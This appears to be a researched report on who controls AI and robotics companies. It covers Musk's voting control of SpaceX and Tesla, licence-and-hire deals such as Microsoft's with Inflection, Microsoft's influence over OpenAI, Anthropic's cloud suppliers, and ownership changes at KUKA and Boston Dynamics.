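SpaceX listed on Nasdaq on June 12, 2026. Its Class A shares have one vote each and its Class B shares have ten. Shortly before the listing, Musk had 85.1 percent of all votes and 93.6 percent of the Class B votes. The sale of new shares slightly reduced his share of all votes. According to To Vima, he had 83.8 percent of the votes and 42.5 percent of the equity after the listing. Estimates of his voting share from late 2026 are about 82 percent.

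These totals include 1.3 billion restricted Class B shares, which Musk can already vote but will keep only if SpaceX meets certain targets. For about a billion of them, one target is a permanent colony of a million people on Mars, as Ervine (2026) explains in *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes ‘Moonshot’ Literal*. Even without these shares and his unexercised options, Musk would have had about 80 percent of the votes before the listing, enough to control the company.

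Class B holders elect 51 percent of the directors, rounded up, which would be five on a board of nine. All shareholders together elect the rest, and Musk holds a majority of the votes in both elections. He can remove any director without giving a reason or calling a meeting, but only a majority of the Class B votes can remove him as a director, chairman or chief executive. SpaceX's directors therefore could not fire Musk as OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman in November 2023, even if all of them except Musk agreed.

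The Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk called this rule "not common", because boards usually keep the formal power to dismiss a chief executive, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. SpaceX's directors can only object or resign. Directors who have the power to dismiss can take away a founder's authority for a few days and explain why, even if he holds most of the votes and can usually replace them. He then has to overrule them in public.

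Musk could keep this protection while owning very little of the company. Before SpaceX published its prospectus, Bebchuk and Kastiel calculated in *Top IPO, Weak Governance* that he could sell down to about 9.1 percent of the equity and still have a majority of all votes, the usual threshold for shares with ten votes each. Under the terms in the prospectus, he could go lower. Class B holders elect most of the board as long as a single Class B share exists, and a Class B share generally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it to an outsider. Musk therefore needs only a majority of the remaining Class B shares. Other people held about 384 million of them in May 2026. If they kept them all, Musk would need slightly more than 384 million, or about 3 percent of the company, to go on choosing most directors and keep his own positions, though he would lose his majority in general votes.

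Bebchuk and Kastiel use a short formula to show why a small stake matters. Suppose a decision gives the controller a private benefit *B* but costs all the shareholders together *L*, and the controller owns a fraction *α* of the shares. The controller gains whenever

*B* > *αL*.

With 42 percent of the equity, Musk would gain from a decision that cost shareholders up to 2.4 times his private benefit. With 3 percent, the limit would be 33 times. In a safety decision, the shareholders' loss, *L*, would include lawsuits and lost customers but not most of the harm to the public.

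Class B shares keep their ten votes each when they pass to Musk's relatives or to certain trusts. SpaceX's investors therefore have to ask, as OpenAI's co-founders did in 2017, who would take control after his death. *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2026) notes that the prospectus does not name the people who would take over his trusts.

### Can SpaceX's shareholders sue instead?

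Shareholders who cannot outvote a controller can sometimes sue the directors on the company's behalf, in a derivative suit. SpaceX, which moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, allows such suits only by shareholders who own at least 3 percent of its stock, alone or as a group. That stake was worth about $53 billion at the listing price, according to Deminor's *How SpaceX’s IPO Locks the Courthouse Door on Shareholders*, which quotes pension fund officials who thought only Musk was likely to have enough. The officials slightly overstated the problem, because funds run by the investor Antonio Gracias held about 4 percent before the listing. But Gracias is unlikely to sue over deals between SpaceX and its insiders, because he is a SpaceX director and his firm leases computing equipment to an xAI subsidiary under contracts worth about $20 billion.

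A shareholder with enough stock would still have to prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's legal powers. A careless decision to release a dangerous model would probably not qualify.

SpaceX's rules also send other disputes with shareholders, including claims under securities law, to the Texas Business Court, where a judge decides without a jury. If a court issues a final ruling refusing to transfer a case there, the case goes to mandatory private arbitration in Houston. Shareholders cannot combine their claims in a class action in either place, so a small investor would often spend more on a case than they could recover. SpaceX acknowledges that courts may refuse to enforce some of these rules.

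Shareholder proposals face a similar obstacle. Anyone who wants a vote on one must first ask holders of at least 67 percent of the voting power for support. Shareholders other than Musk hold less than 20 percent in total, so anyone proposing to limit his power would have to ask him for support.

### Musk's "robot army" and the Tesla pay award

Tesla's ordinary shares have one vote each. In January 2024 Musk wrote that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics without about 25 percent of the votes. He said that would give him influence but still let other shareholders overturn his decisions. In October 2025 he told investors on an earnings call that his biggest concern was whether they could oust him after he had built a "robot army" of Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. He said he wanted strong influence over it rather than control.

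His fear was reasonable. A hostile takeover of a company that can update a million robots remotely would be very dangerous, and a holder with a fifth of the votes can lose a proxy fight. But the same robots would also make it more important that someone can remove a leader who misuses them.

*Tesla shareholders approve $1 trillion pay package for Elon Musk* (Jacobs, 2025) reports that about 75 percent of the votes cast on November 6, 2025, supported a pay award that could raise Musk's stake from about 13 percent to 25 percent. The award has 12 parts, each worth about one percentage point of ownership. The first requires Tesla to reach a market value of $2 trillion, and the last requires $8.5 trillion. Musk must also meet profit and production targets, one of which is to deploy a million Optimus robots, so his voting power could grow as Tesla deploys more of them.

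Texas law let Musk vote his own shares for the pay award, and Tesla's board had warned that he might leave if shareholders rejected it, according to Outlook Business' *Tesla Shareholders Approve Elon Musk’s Record $1 Tn Pay Package*. Norway's sovereign wealth fund opposed the award, but the prospect of losing Musk gave other shareholders a reason to approve it, much as the threat of mass resignations had influenced OpenAI's directors.

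Musk now has about 20 percent of Tesla's votes. The award does not explain the increase from the 13 or 15 percent reported at the time of the vote, because Tesla's value stayed just below $2 trillion even at its highest share price in the year to December 2026. SpaceX's prospectus gives his stake as about 20 percent in the month of the vote, probably because it counts options he had not yet exercised.

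### Why a 54 percent vote did not end Tesla's staggered board

Tesla's shareholders can remove Musk, but very few want to. When they met again on December 3, 2026, they re-elected three of the nine directors for three-year terms, including Musk, who received over 95 percent of the votes cast. Even if he voted a fifth of all Tesla's shares for himself, about 94 percent of the other votes for or against him were in favour.

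Robyn Denholm, who chairs Tesla's board, received 75.4 percent of the vote. ISS and Glass Lewis, which advise large investors on how to vote, had recommended voting against her, mainly because the board had not acted on an earlier vote to end its staggered elections. Glass Lewis also criticised the company's pay practices and the board's lack of diversity, according to Head Topics' *Tesla Fights to Keep Chairwoman Robyn Denholm*.

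The earlier vote, held at the same meeting as the vote on the pay award, was 1.33 billion for annual elections of every director and 1.12 billion against, a majority of 54 percent. UA.News' *Tesla shareholders vote on re-election of chair Denholm* reports that ISS thought the board should have followed this with a binding proposal in 2026. Tesla replied that changing its governing documents takes two-thirds of all outstanding shares, not just two-thirds of the shares voted. With the 3.95 billion shares Tesla had in October 2026, that would be 2.64 billion votes, about twice as many as the proposal received.

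This rule comes close to giving Musk a veto. In December 2026, holders of 73.6 percent of Tesla's shares voted in the director elections. If Musk owned a fifth of all shares, everyone else's votes came to less than 54 percent of the total. At that turnout, the other shareholders could not change the rule without him even if they all agreed. In 2022, Tesla's board proposed two-year terms for directors and an end to the supermajority requirements, but both proposals failed to win the necessary supermajority, according to Moneycontrol's *Tesla shareholders approve 3-1 stock split, second in about two years*.

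Large investors disagreed about the 2026 election. The California pension fund CalPERS voted against all three directors, saying that Denholm and the former Tesla executive JB Straubel were not independent enough of Musk. Norway's fund supported all three but opposed the executives' pay. Cathie Wood, whose firm ARK Invest has long backed Tesla, argued that the company needed an experienced board while it was making large bets on robotaxis and Optimus, according to *Tesla Aktie* (2026), an article on the German site AktienCheck. A staggered board provides continuity, but it would also slow down shareholders who had lost confidence in the directors and wanted to replace them.

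### The proposed merger of Tesla and SpaceX

On October 20, 2026, Musk said during a SpaceX earnings call that merging SpaceX and Tesla would be a good idea. He called himself a "conflicted party", since he runs both, and said he could not take part in the negotiations. Each company has assigned the negotiations to a special committee of independent directors. Denholm, who leads Tesla's committee, told shareholders on December 3 that the two sides had made progress but "have not yet reached agreement", according to The Business Times' *Tesla chair steers clear of SpaceX deal at annual meeting*. The companies had announced no deal by December 4.

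Musk has withdrawn from negotiations over a merger of Tesla and SpaceX, but he must still approve any deal. SpaceX's filings require approval from its committee, its board and Musk, its controlling shareholder, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Wants to Merge Tesla, SpaceX* (2026). At Tesla, the committee must recommend a deal before it can go to shareholders.

Holders of a majority of all outstanding Tesla shares would then have to vote for the merger. *Tesla Aktie* (2026), another AktienCheck article, calculates that this would take about 68 percent of the votes cast at December's turnout. If Musk could vote his own fifth of the shares in favour, the merger would need only about 56 percent of the other votes. A separate requirement for a majority of the shareholders unconnected with Musk would remove that advantage.

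In 2016 Tesla bought SolarCity, a solar energy company that Musk's cousins had founded and whose board he chaired. A Delaware court cleared the purchase after years of litigation but said Tesla should have used an independent committee, according to *Wall St says Tesla-SpaceX deal inevitable but Musk says it's not certain* (2026). The two committees correct that mistake if their members are independent. CalPERS doubts that Denholm is independent. She has described the wealth she gained from Tesla's stock options as "life changing".

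Barclays expects SpaceX to buy Tesla with its own shares. Musk would then own about 37 percent of the combined company and have about 56 percent of its votes, according to Asianet Newsable's *Tesla-SpaceX Merger Could Be Announced As Early As Before December AGM*. Other analysts estimate that he would have 57 or 58 percent of the votes.

These estimates of his voting power may be too low. Barclays valued SpaceX at $2.1 trillion and Tesla at $1.5 trillion, and put Musk's share of SpaceX's votes at 82 percent. An average of his voting power at the two companies, weighted by their values, gives the same result:

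(82% × 2.1 + 20% × 1.5) / 3.6 = 56%.

That average is correct only if Tesla's shareholders receive as many votes per dollar of value as SpaceX's existing shareholders have. But SpaceX could pay them in Class A shares, which have one vote each. At the October price of about $152, SpaceX would need to issue roughly 10 billion of these shares, and its existing shares have about 64 billion votes. Musk would then have about three-quarters of the total votes.

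Either way, Musk would have far more than the 25 percent he asked for in 2024. If SpaceX kept its charter, Tesla's shareholders would also lose the power to replace the person in charge of Optimus. Tesla's committee could try to prevent this by negotiating over the charter as well as the price. For example, it could insist that the combined company's board be able to dismiss its chief executive.

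### How Meta and Alphabet compare

Other founders of large AI developers also have most of the votes. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg had about 61 percent at Meta, while Larry Page and Sergey Brin together had just over half at Alphabet, Google's parent company. *Reading SpaceX's S-1* (2026) notes that their ten-vote shares also generally lose the extra votes when sold to outsiders.

Both boards still have the formal power to dismiss the chief executive. Zuckerberg could replace any directors who used it against him, so his position is close to Musk's. Alphabet is different because neither founder alone has a majority of the votes, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is not a founder. Its board could dismiss Pichai if Page and Brin agreed or did not object.

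### Does a founder's permanent control make AI safer?

Permanent control could make an AI company safer by keeping out hostile buyers and letting a founder accept lower profits for a time without fear of dismissal. The law professors Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani argue in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016) that a founder may see value in a plan that investors cannot yet judge, and needs control to carry it out. A founder who wanted to hold back a dangerous model for a year could make the same case. SpaceX defends its rules more narrowly, as a way to discourage coercive or inadequate bids and make buyers negotiate.

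Bebchuk and Kastiel accept that Musk may be the best person to run SpaceX today. They object to making his control permanent, since he was 54 when the company listed and could still be in charge at 84. They cite Sumner Redstone, who controlled the media company Viacom in his nineties, when he reportedly could not speak, stand or write clearly. They also point out that SpaceX's rules protect Musk's job without requiring him to spend any particular amount of time on it.

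In an earlier article, from 2017, they argued that the benefits of a founder's control shrink over time while its drawbacks grow. The usual remedy is to end the extra votes seven to 15 years after listing, according to the National Law Review. SpaceX has no such limit. Even the shortest one would leave Musk in control until 2033, a long time in an industry that releases new models every few months. A time limit would help with an ageing founder or an unsuitable heir, but it would not prevent a reckless decision made before it took effect.

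A founder can gain from bad rules even when they lower the value of his own shares. In a hypothetical example from Bebchuk and Kastiel, a set of rules gives Musk $100 million in private benefits and costs all the shareholders together $200 million. With 40 percent of the equity, he bears $80 million of the loss and still comes out $20 million ahead. They were answering economists who argue that founders already pay for bad rules because investors offer less for the shares. That argument is weaker still for safety, because investors have little reason to pay less for shares in a company whose mistakes would mostly harm other people.

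Critics of founder control prefer equal voting rights. The Council of Institutional Investors (2026), which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, urged SpaceX to give every share one vote. This would make Musk more accountable to investors, but they might want him to release models faster. Tesla's shareholders can already vote against Musk, and they support him overwhelmingly. Equal votes would therefore do little for safety unless the directors were willing to act on what they knew.

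Directors can see internal test results and incident reports that shareholders never see, so they may be the first to recognise that a leader has become reckless. If they cannot dismiss him, pressure has to come from employees, customers, lenders and governments. These groups can be powerful, as OpenAI's staff showed, but most would learn about a problem later than the board.

A company can keep out hostile buyers and still let its board dismiss the chief executive. Nobody can buy control of OpenAI or Anthropic on the stock market, yet their directors have that power. Sam Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023 shows that a dismissal may not last, but it does not show that boards are better off without the power. The danger of a hostile takeover therefore justifies some protection for SpaceX, but not the rule that only Class B holders can remove Musk. Anyone who defends that rule has to believe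 that his judgement, and later that of his heirs, will always be safer than the board's.

SpaceX could keep its ten-vote Class B shares and still let independent directors suspend the chief executive for a limited period after a serious safety failure. Musk would have to approve this because it would change the rights of those shares.

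## How does control change hands without a hostile bid?

Google bought the AI developer DeepMind in 2014 in a deal agreed with its owners. Since 2024 several large companies have instead hired a start-up's staff and licensed its technology, which gives them many of the benefits of control without buying the company. A cloud provider or investor can also gain influence over an AI developer that depends on it for computing power or money.

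### Google's purchase of DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory whose founders included Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. It reportedly paid more than $500 million, according to a 2025 report by US Federal Trade Commission staff. Facebook had also wanted DeepMind. Google agreed to set up an ethics board, Efrati (2014) reported in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*.

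DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power before the sale to Google, while two large companies wanted to buy the company. Afterwards Google chose DeepMind's directors, so the founders could not outvote Google if it neglected the ethics board. Google has never published the ethics board's membership or any of its decisions.

DeepMind's leaders then spent years asking for more independence. According to a Verge article reproduced on techyes, the founders suggested giving DeepMind the legal structure of a nonprofit, because they thought no single company should control the powerful AI they were researching. Google replied that this made little sense after it had put so much money into DeepMind. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) reports that DeepMind's leaders also proposed a partial spin-out. Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in April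 2021.

According to Fudzilla (2021), Hassabis told staff that a board of mostly senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. Suleyman, who had moved to Google, sat on this board, and DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, was about to join. They knew the technology well, but they worked for the company whose projects they reviewed. They also had no power over Google's directors, whereas Anthropic's trustees elect most of its board.

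Google had already closed a more independent body, an outside panel that had reviewed DeepMind's work with Britain's public health service since 2016. Google dissolved the panel in 2019, the same month it cancelled a new AI advisory council after criticism of some of its members, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*.

In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined laboratory, which builds Gemini, Google's main family of models. Hassabis therefore has authority over much more of Google's AI than he did in 2014, but Alphabet can still overrule or replace him.

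Most of what outsiders know about the negotiations comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. These accounts do not describe Google overruling DeepMind on a particular safety decision, so they are better evidence of who had the power than of how Google used it.

### How Microsoft hired most of Inflection

Microsoft's deal with Suleyman's next company, Inflection, became the best-documented example of a licence-and-hire deal, in which a large company licenses a start-up's technology and hires its key staff without buying the start-up itself. Suleyman founded Inflection in 2022 with Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman, and it built a chatbot called Pi. On March 19, 2024, Microsoft announced that it had hired several of Inflection's employees, who turned out to be almost the whole team.

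The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated the agreements and described them in *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). Microsoft made each employee a separate job offer, and the offers did not depend on a minimum number of people accepting. Some employees stayed at Inflection or went elsewhere. Microsoft appointed Suleyman chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, and Simonyan its chief scientist.

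Microsoft also paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology, which Inflection still owned and could license to other companies. Without the licence, Inflection could have sued if its former staff reused their old work at Microsoft.

Inflection and its shareholders accepted a further payment in return for agreeing not to sue Microsoft for recruiting the staff. The CMA's published decision omits the sums, but Reuters' *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) puts the deal at $650 million, which the companies described as a licensing fee. The shareholders kept their shares in Inflection, but the company had lost most of the people who made those shares valuable.

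Inflection appointed Sean White as its new chief executive on the day of the announcement and turned to selling AI to businesses. Microsoft increased its credit line to Inflection and assigned some of the former employees to give it technical support for a transition period. Five months later, Inflection announced a limit on how many messages Pi's free users could send, to reduce the strain on its chips.

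Microsoft wanted Inflection's team and could now decide what that team built. It did not gain control of the company, because the same shareholders could still elect the directors. Microsoft told the CMA that buying all of Inflection would have brought no real benefit. It already had a chatbot, Copilot, and did not want the users or brand of Inflection's chatbot, Pi.

A start-up's board has to approve the licence and the waiver, so a deal like this is formally friendly. But the directors may have little choice, because if they refuse, the staff can still resign and join the large company, and the shareholders may then get nothing. Microsoft's offer of jobs to OpenAI's staff in November 2023 put similar pressure on OpenAI's directors.

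### Why merger review may not apply

The US Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify the government before a large acquisition. The threshold was roughly $134 million in 2026, according to the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank. The American Action Forum, another think tank, notes that the requirement applies only when a company buys voting shares or assets. Hiring people involves neither, and companies argue that a non-exclusive licence does not transfer an asset because the start-up still owns the technology. The authorities can investigate a deal that companies did not report, but by then the staff have usually moved.

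British law is broader, because the CMA can review a deal when two "enterprises" cease to be distinct, and an enterprise is all or part of the activities of a business, whatever legal entity runs them. Microsoft argued that it had acquired only separate inputs, much as any employer does when it recruits. It said that individual employees had chosen to resign, and that Inflection still owned its products and decided their future.

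The CMA rejected this argument. Microsoft had obtained a team with existing projects, shared knowledge and established ways of working, which it could not have assembled by hiring the same number of people on the open market. AI technology also dates quickly, so an AI company's intellectual property is unlikely to keep its value without people who can develop it. The CMA concluded that hiring such a team could count as a merger even without the licence.

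The CMA still cleared the deal in September 2024, because Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had a very small share of British chatbot use and competitors could easily copy the features Inflection was developing. The CMA's test was whether the deal would substantially reduce competition, so it could also have cleared a deal that dissolved an excellent safety team at a company with few customers.

Other large companies have made similar deals. The FTC's staff report lists Amazon's deal with Adept and Google's with Character.AI, and Reuters gives the sum for Meta's deal with Scale AI. The National Law Review's *Nvidia-Groq AI Deal* reports estimates of $17 billion to $20 billion for Nvidia's deal with the chip designer Groq. The amounts for Character.AI and for Windsurf, which made a coding assistant, are the ones the press reported most widely.

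| Deal | Announced | Reported sum |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | March 2024 | $650 million |
| Amazon and Adept | June 2024 | Not announced |
| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | $2.7 billion |
| Meta and Scale AI | June 2025 | $15 billion |
| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | $2.4 billion |
| Nvidia and Groq | December 2025 | $17–20 billion |

Meta's deal differs from the others because Meta also bought a large stake in Scale AI, but the shares carried no votes. Alexandr Wang, who was Scale AI's chief executive, now leads Meta's work on AI.

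Nvidia paid more than twice the roughly $7 billion at which investors had last valued Groq, in return for a non-exclusive licence and some of the staff. Roughly 80 percent of Groq's engineers reportedly moved to Nvidia, along with its chief executive, Jonathan Ross. Legal scholars quoted by the Progressive Policy Institute call the payment "really a means to pay off" Groq's venture capital investors. But Groq still sells cloud computing, and in August 2026 it announced it was raising $350 million, partly from Nvidia.

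US authorities have not yet reached a conclusion about these deals. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in January 2026 that the agency was beginning to examine whether companies were using them to avoid merger review. Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal urged the FTC and the Justice Department not to allow this. The Justice Department had already opened an investigation into the Groq deal, according to The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia's licensing deal with Groq*. The article's sources expected the department might fine Nvidia if it found wrongdoing but would probably not undo the deal. A fine alone might not deter Nvidia, which has a market value of $5.4 trillion, from making a similar deal again.

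There is no public account of what happened to the safety staff or safety policies of Inflection, Adept, Character.AI or Windsurf after these deals. Employees who move would normally work under their new employer's rules. The start-up remains responsible for any promises it has made about its existing products, even if the people who knew how to keep them have left.

### Microsoft's rights over OpenAI

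Microsoft has never been able to choose a majority of OpenAI's directors, but it has had considerable influence over the company. British merger law distinguishes "material influence" over a company's policy from "de facto control", the ability to determine that policy. Neither requires a majority of the board. After Sam Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023, the Competition and Markets Authority investigated whether Microsoft had moved from influence to control, and published its findings in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025).

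Microsoft's 2019 and 2021 agreements with OpenAI gave it the right to appoint a director to the nonprofit's board. Microsoft never used this right, and the agreement that replaced the earlier ones in January 2023 did not include it.

Microsoft's stronger source of influence was computing power. OpenAI could train and run its models only on computers supplied by Microsoft, and its need for them grew very quickly. The CMA found that Microsoft's control of this supply put significant pressure on OpenAI and had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and work with customers of other cloud providers. In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about collaborating with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. Microsoft did accept a different deal, which put ChatGPT on Apple's devices.

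OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft could neither control nor materially influence it. In September 2024, while the two companies were renegotiating their partnership, OpenAI described possible levers that Microsoft held over five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used them. By then OpenAI had an interest in loosening the contract, so its later evidence needs some caution, but the CMA found support for that evidence in both companies' internal documents.

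In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but did not control it. OpenAI had found other investors, made some decisions that went against Microsoft's interests, and just gained more freedom to buy computing power elsewhere. Microsoft acknowledged having had material influence since 2019, but too much time had passed for the CMA to review the original investment. The CMA had not investigated in 2019, when OpenAI was selling nothing in the UK. A company can therefore gain influence over a developer while it is small, and the authorities may be too late to review that influence once the developer becomes important.

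Microsoft has given up much of its exclusivity since then. The table summarises the terms described by the CMA, by Microsoft (2025) when OpenAI restructured, and by Microsoft (2026) after a further renegotiation. Azure is Microsoft's cloud service, and the API lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models.

| | January 2023 | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply of computing power | Microsoft only | Microsoft had first refusal on new capacity | Microsoft lost first refusal | Microsoft was the main cloud partner |
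| Where OpenAI could sell its models | Azure only | API on Azure only | API on Azure only, until AGI | Any cloud, but usually Azure first |
| Microsoft's licence | Exclusive, with AGI left out | Exclusive, with AGI left out | Exclusive until AGI, then continuing to 2032 | Non-exclusive, to 2032 |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue | A share of revenue | A share of revenue until experts confirmed AGI | A capped share of revenue, to 2030 |

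The last change followed a dispute over OpenAI's plans to use another cloud provider. Microsoft had reportedly considered suing OpenAI and Amazon over a $50 billion cloud agreement that it thought might violate its exclusive rights, according to Quartz (2026).

Microsoft could still refuse to invest more or to supply computing power beyond what it has promised. The companies' announcements do not give a notice period for ending the existing supply. Cutting OpenAI off would be expensive for Microsoft. In October 2025, its stake in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion, and OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

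### Who could stop the use of an OpenAI model?

The most important safety term in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft originally excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence, so OpenAI could have kept its most powerful system from its largest investor. Only OpenAI could declare that it had reached AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI would do so too early, since a declaration could have ended or changed Microsoft's rights.

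In October 2025 OpenAI gave up this power. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft's licence would also cover later models, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The panel made it harder for OpenAI to use a declaration as a bargaining tactic. But the guardrails were much less clear than OpenAI's earlier right to withhold AGI from Microsoft, since the October announcement did not define them or name anyone to enforce them. The April 2026 announcement does not mention them.

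The October terms also preserved Microsoft's rights to the weights of OpenAI's models. If OpenAI withdrew a dangerous model from its own products, Microsoft might still be able to offer it on Azure. Neither announcement says whether OpenAI could make Microsoft withdraw the model too, though the companies may have agreed on this privately. If OpenAI has no such right, the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee could halt OpenAI's release of a model without ending its use.

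There is less evidence that Microsoft has interfered with OpenAI's safety work. OpenAI told the CMA that it alone decides how to divide its resources between research, safety and commercial products. The CMA's published examples of pressure all concern commercial matters, although the regulator removed many details at the companies' request.

### Anthropic's suppliers and investors

Amazon and Google each supply Anthropic with computing power, sell access to its models and own shares in it that normally carry no votes. They also develop their own AI models. The FTC's staff report studied both partnerships, along with Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. It found that at least one let the cloud provider's executives advise the AI developer, and at least one gave the provider advance notice of important decisions. The published version does not identify them. An investor with such rights but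 no votes could still object to a plan before the developer's board approved it.

Amazon invested another $4 billion in Anthropic in November 2024 and became its main partner for training models. Anthropic also agreed to use Amazon's AI chips, which could slow any move of that work elsewhere. By October 2026 Anthropic had promised to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi. Its cloud agreements totaled around $450 billion over seven to ten years.

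No single supplier has the position at Anthropic that Microsoft held at OpenAI in 2023. Google and Amazon each account for about a quarter of the $450 billion. Either could refuse to sell Anthropic more capacity or to invest in it again, and could stop offering Anthropic's models to cloud customers when the contracts allowed. Most of the cloud agreements are noncancelable, which protects the suppliers' income. Public reports do not include how much notice Amazon or Google would have to give before ending supply.

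The CMA has opened and closed inquiries into both partnerships. It also accepted that Microsoft did not have material influence over the French AI developer Mistral, according to the law firm Weil. For supply contracts, the CMA asks whether the developer depends so heavily on the supplier that the supplier can influence its commercial policy. That is a reasonable test of market power, but a supplier without that much influence could still have enough leverage to affect one urgent safety decision.

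Anthropic has less protection in its contract with its rival SpaceX, because either company can end it with 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that the contract is worth nearly $45 billion and runs to May 2029. At $1.25 billion a month, the 90 days of computing that Anthropic can count on are worth about $3.75 billion, or 8 percent of the total.

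Anthropic's annual fee of $15 billion is about twice what it spent on all its computing in 2025. SpaceX may also want the chips itself. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's prospectus, which says the company was training its own model, Grok 5, at one of the two data centres where Anthropic rents capacity. Elon Musk could direct SpaceX to give notice, and Anthropic's shareholders and trustees would have no say.

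SpaceX has a strong reason to continue the contract, because it brings in more than twice the $6.6 billion adjusted profit that Semafor reports for the whole company in 2025. Anthropic could also use its large cash reserves to rent chips elsewhere, if enough were available. If it could not replace SpaceX's chips within three months, it would have to cut back on serving customers, training new models or safety research, all of which use the same chips. There is no documented case of SpaceX, Amazon or Google using its position to change a safety decision at Anthropic.

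## What happens to robot makers when their owners change?

The appliance maker Midea bought KUKA, the carmaker Hyundai bought Boston Dynamics, and iRobot's main supplier took over iRobot through insolvency proceedings. The company's board or existing owner agreed each time, so none of these was a hostile takeover. Politicians and customers still worried about what the new owners would do with the technology, the robots and the data.

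### KUKA under Midea

KUKA, based in Augsburg, Germany, makes industrial robots, many of them for car factories. In May 2016, the Chinese company Midea, which already owned 13.5 percent of KUKA, announced a tender offer at €115 a share. The offer was 36 percent above the share price before the approach became public, according to Gulf Times, and valued KUKA at €4.6 billion, according to Canadian Manufacturing's *Chinese suitor Midea vows Kuka will stay independent after takeover*. Midea said it wanted at least 30 percent, the level at which German law requires a buyer to bid for all the shares.

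German politicians feared that the country would lose important technology. The economy minister, Sigmar Gabriel, led a search for a European bidder but had received no offers by early July, according to Gulf News' *China’s Midea buys stake in Germany’s Kuka for $1.3b*. On a visit to Beijing in June, Chancellor Angela Merkel signalled that she would not try to prevent the sale, Shine reported.

The engineering group Voith then sold Midea its 25.1 percent stake for about €1.2 billion, according to Fortune's *Kuka Investor to Sell 25% Stake to Chinese Bidder Midea* (2016). Voith could have been a serious obstacle, because a holder of more than a quarter of the votes can block changes to a German company's charter. Midea had 85.69 percent of the shares by July 21, 2016, according to Robohub's *Midea now owns 85.69% of KUKA’s shares* (2016). By November 2021 it had more than 95 percent.

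KUKA's boards recommended Midea's offer after negotiating guarantees that lasted until the end of 2023. KUKA (2016) announced that Midea would keep the robot maker's sites and jobs, respect its executives' independence and leave it on the stock exchange. Midea also promised not to seek a domination agreement, a contract that lets a German parent company give a subsidiary's managers binding orders. Databases holding customers' and suppliers' confidential data had to stay where they were, and Midea could not access them. This mattered to carmakers because a robot supplier learns a good deal about how their factories work.

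During the bid, Midea called KUKA's managers critical to its success. Till Reuter, the chief executive who had negotiated the guarantees, left in December 2018, five years before they expired. The published terms protected the executives' independence but did not guarantee their jobs, so his departure does not show that Midea broke the agreement.

Midea's promise about KUKA's stock exchange listing did not last until 2023. In November 2021 Midea asked for a squeeze-out, a procedure that lets a holder of at least 95 percent of a German company make the remaining shareholders sell for cash. KUKA's *Midea submits formal request for transfer of the shares* (2021) says that the company's boards no longer saw a need for a listing, and that Midea was still honouring the 2016 agreement. The original wording left room for this, because in KUKA's *Tender Offer Midea Group* (2016) Midea "committed"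 not to reorganise the group but only "declared" that it did not aim to delist it. Once KUKA's boards had accepted the change, the company was unlikely to sue to stop it. Shareholders voted on the squeeze-out at the 2022 annual meeting, where Midea had more than enough votes to pass it alone.

Midea also promised to keep KUKA's production site and leading research centre in Augsburg until at least the end of 2025, which has now passed, and to raise the annual research budget by at least 15 percent from its 2021 level. There is no documented case of Midea taking customers' data while the guarantees were in force, so public evidence does not support the worst fears of 2016. But outsiders would struggle to detect a quiet transfer of know-how, and the guarantees may have helped to prevent one. Germany later tightened its investment law.

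### Boston Dynamics and the ban on weapons

Boston Dynamics has had three corporate owners. Google bought it in December 2013, and in June 2017 the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to buy it from Google's parent, Alphabet. Hyundai acquired 80 percent from SoftBank for $880 million in 2021, according to The Korea Herald's *Hyundai Motor Group to take full control of Boston Dynamics*.

The US military paid for much of Boston Dynamics' early work. According to Radio-Canada's *Boston Dynamics et d’autres entreprises signent une lettre contre l’armement des robots*, the military hoped the robots could carry soldiers' equipment but gave up on the idea because they were too noisy. When Google bought the company, it said it would honour existing military contracts but did not plan to become a military contractor itself.

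By June 2020, when SoftBank owned it, Boston Dynamics was selling its four-legged robot Spot online for just under $75,000. Buyers had to agree not to arm it or use it to hurt or intimidate anyone, according to CBS News' *Dog-Like Robot 'Spot' From Boston Dynamics Now On Sale For $75,000*. The company refused a customer who wanted Spot for a haunted house. NDTV reported that Michael Perry, then a vice president, said the main aim was to make people trust robots. The ban on weapons predates Hyundai's ownership, and the company had both commercial and ethical reasons for it.

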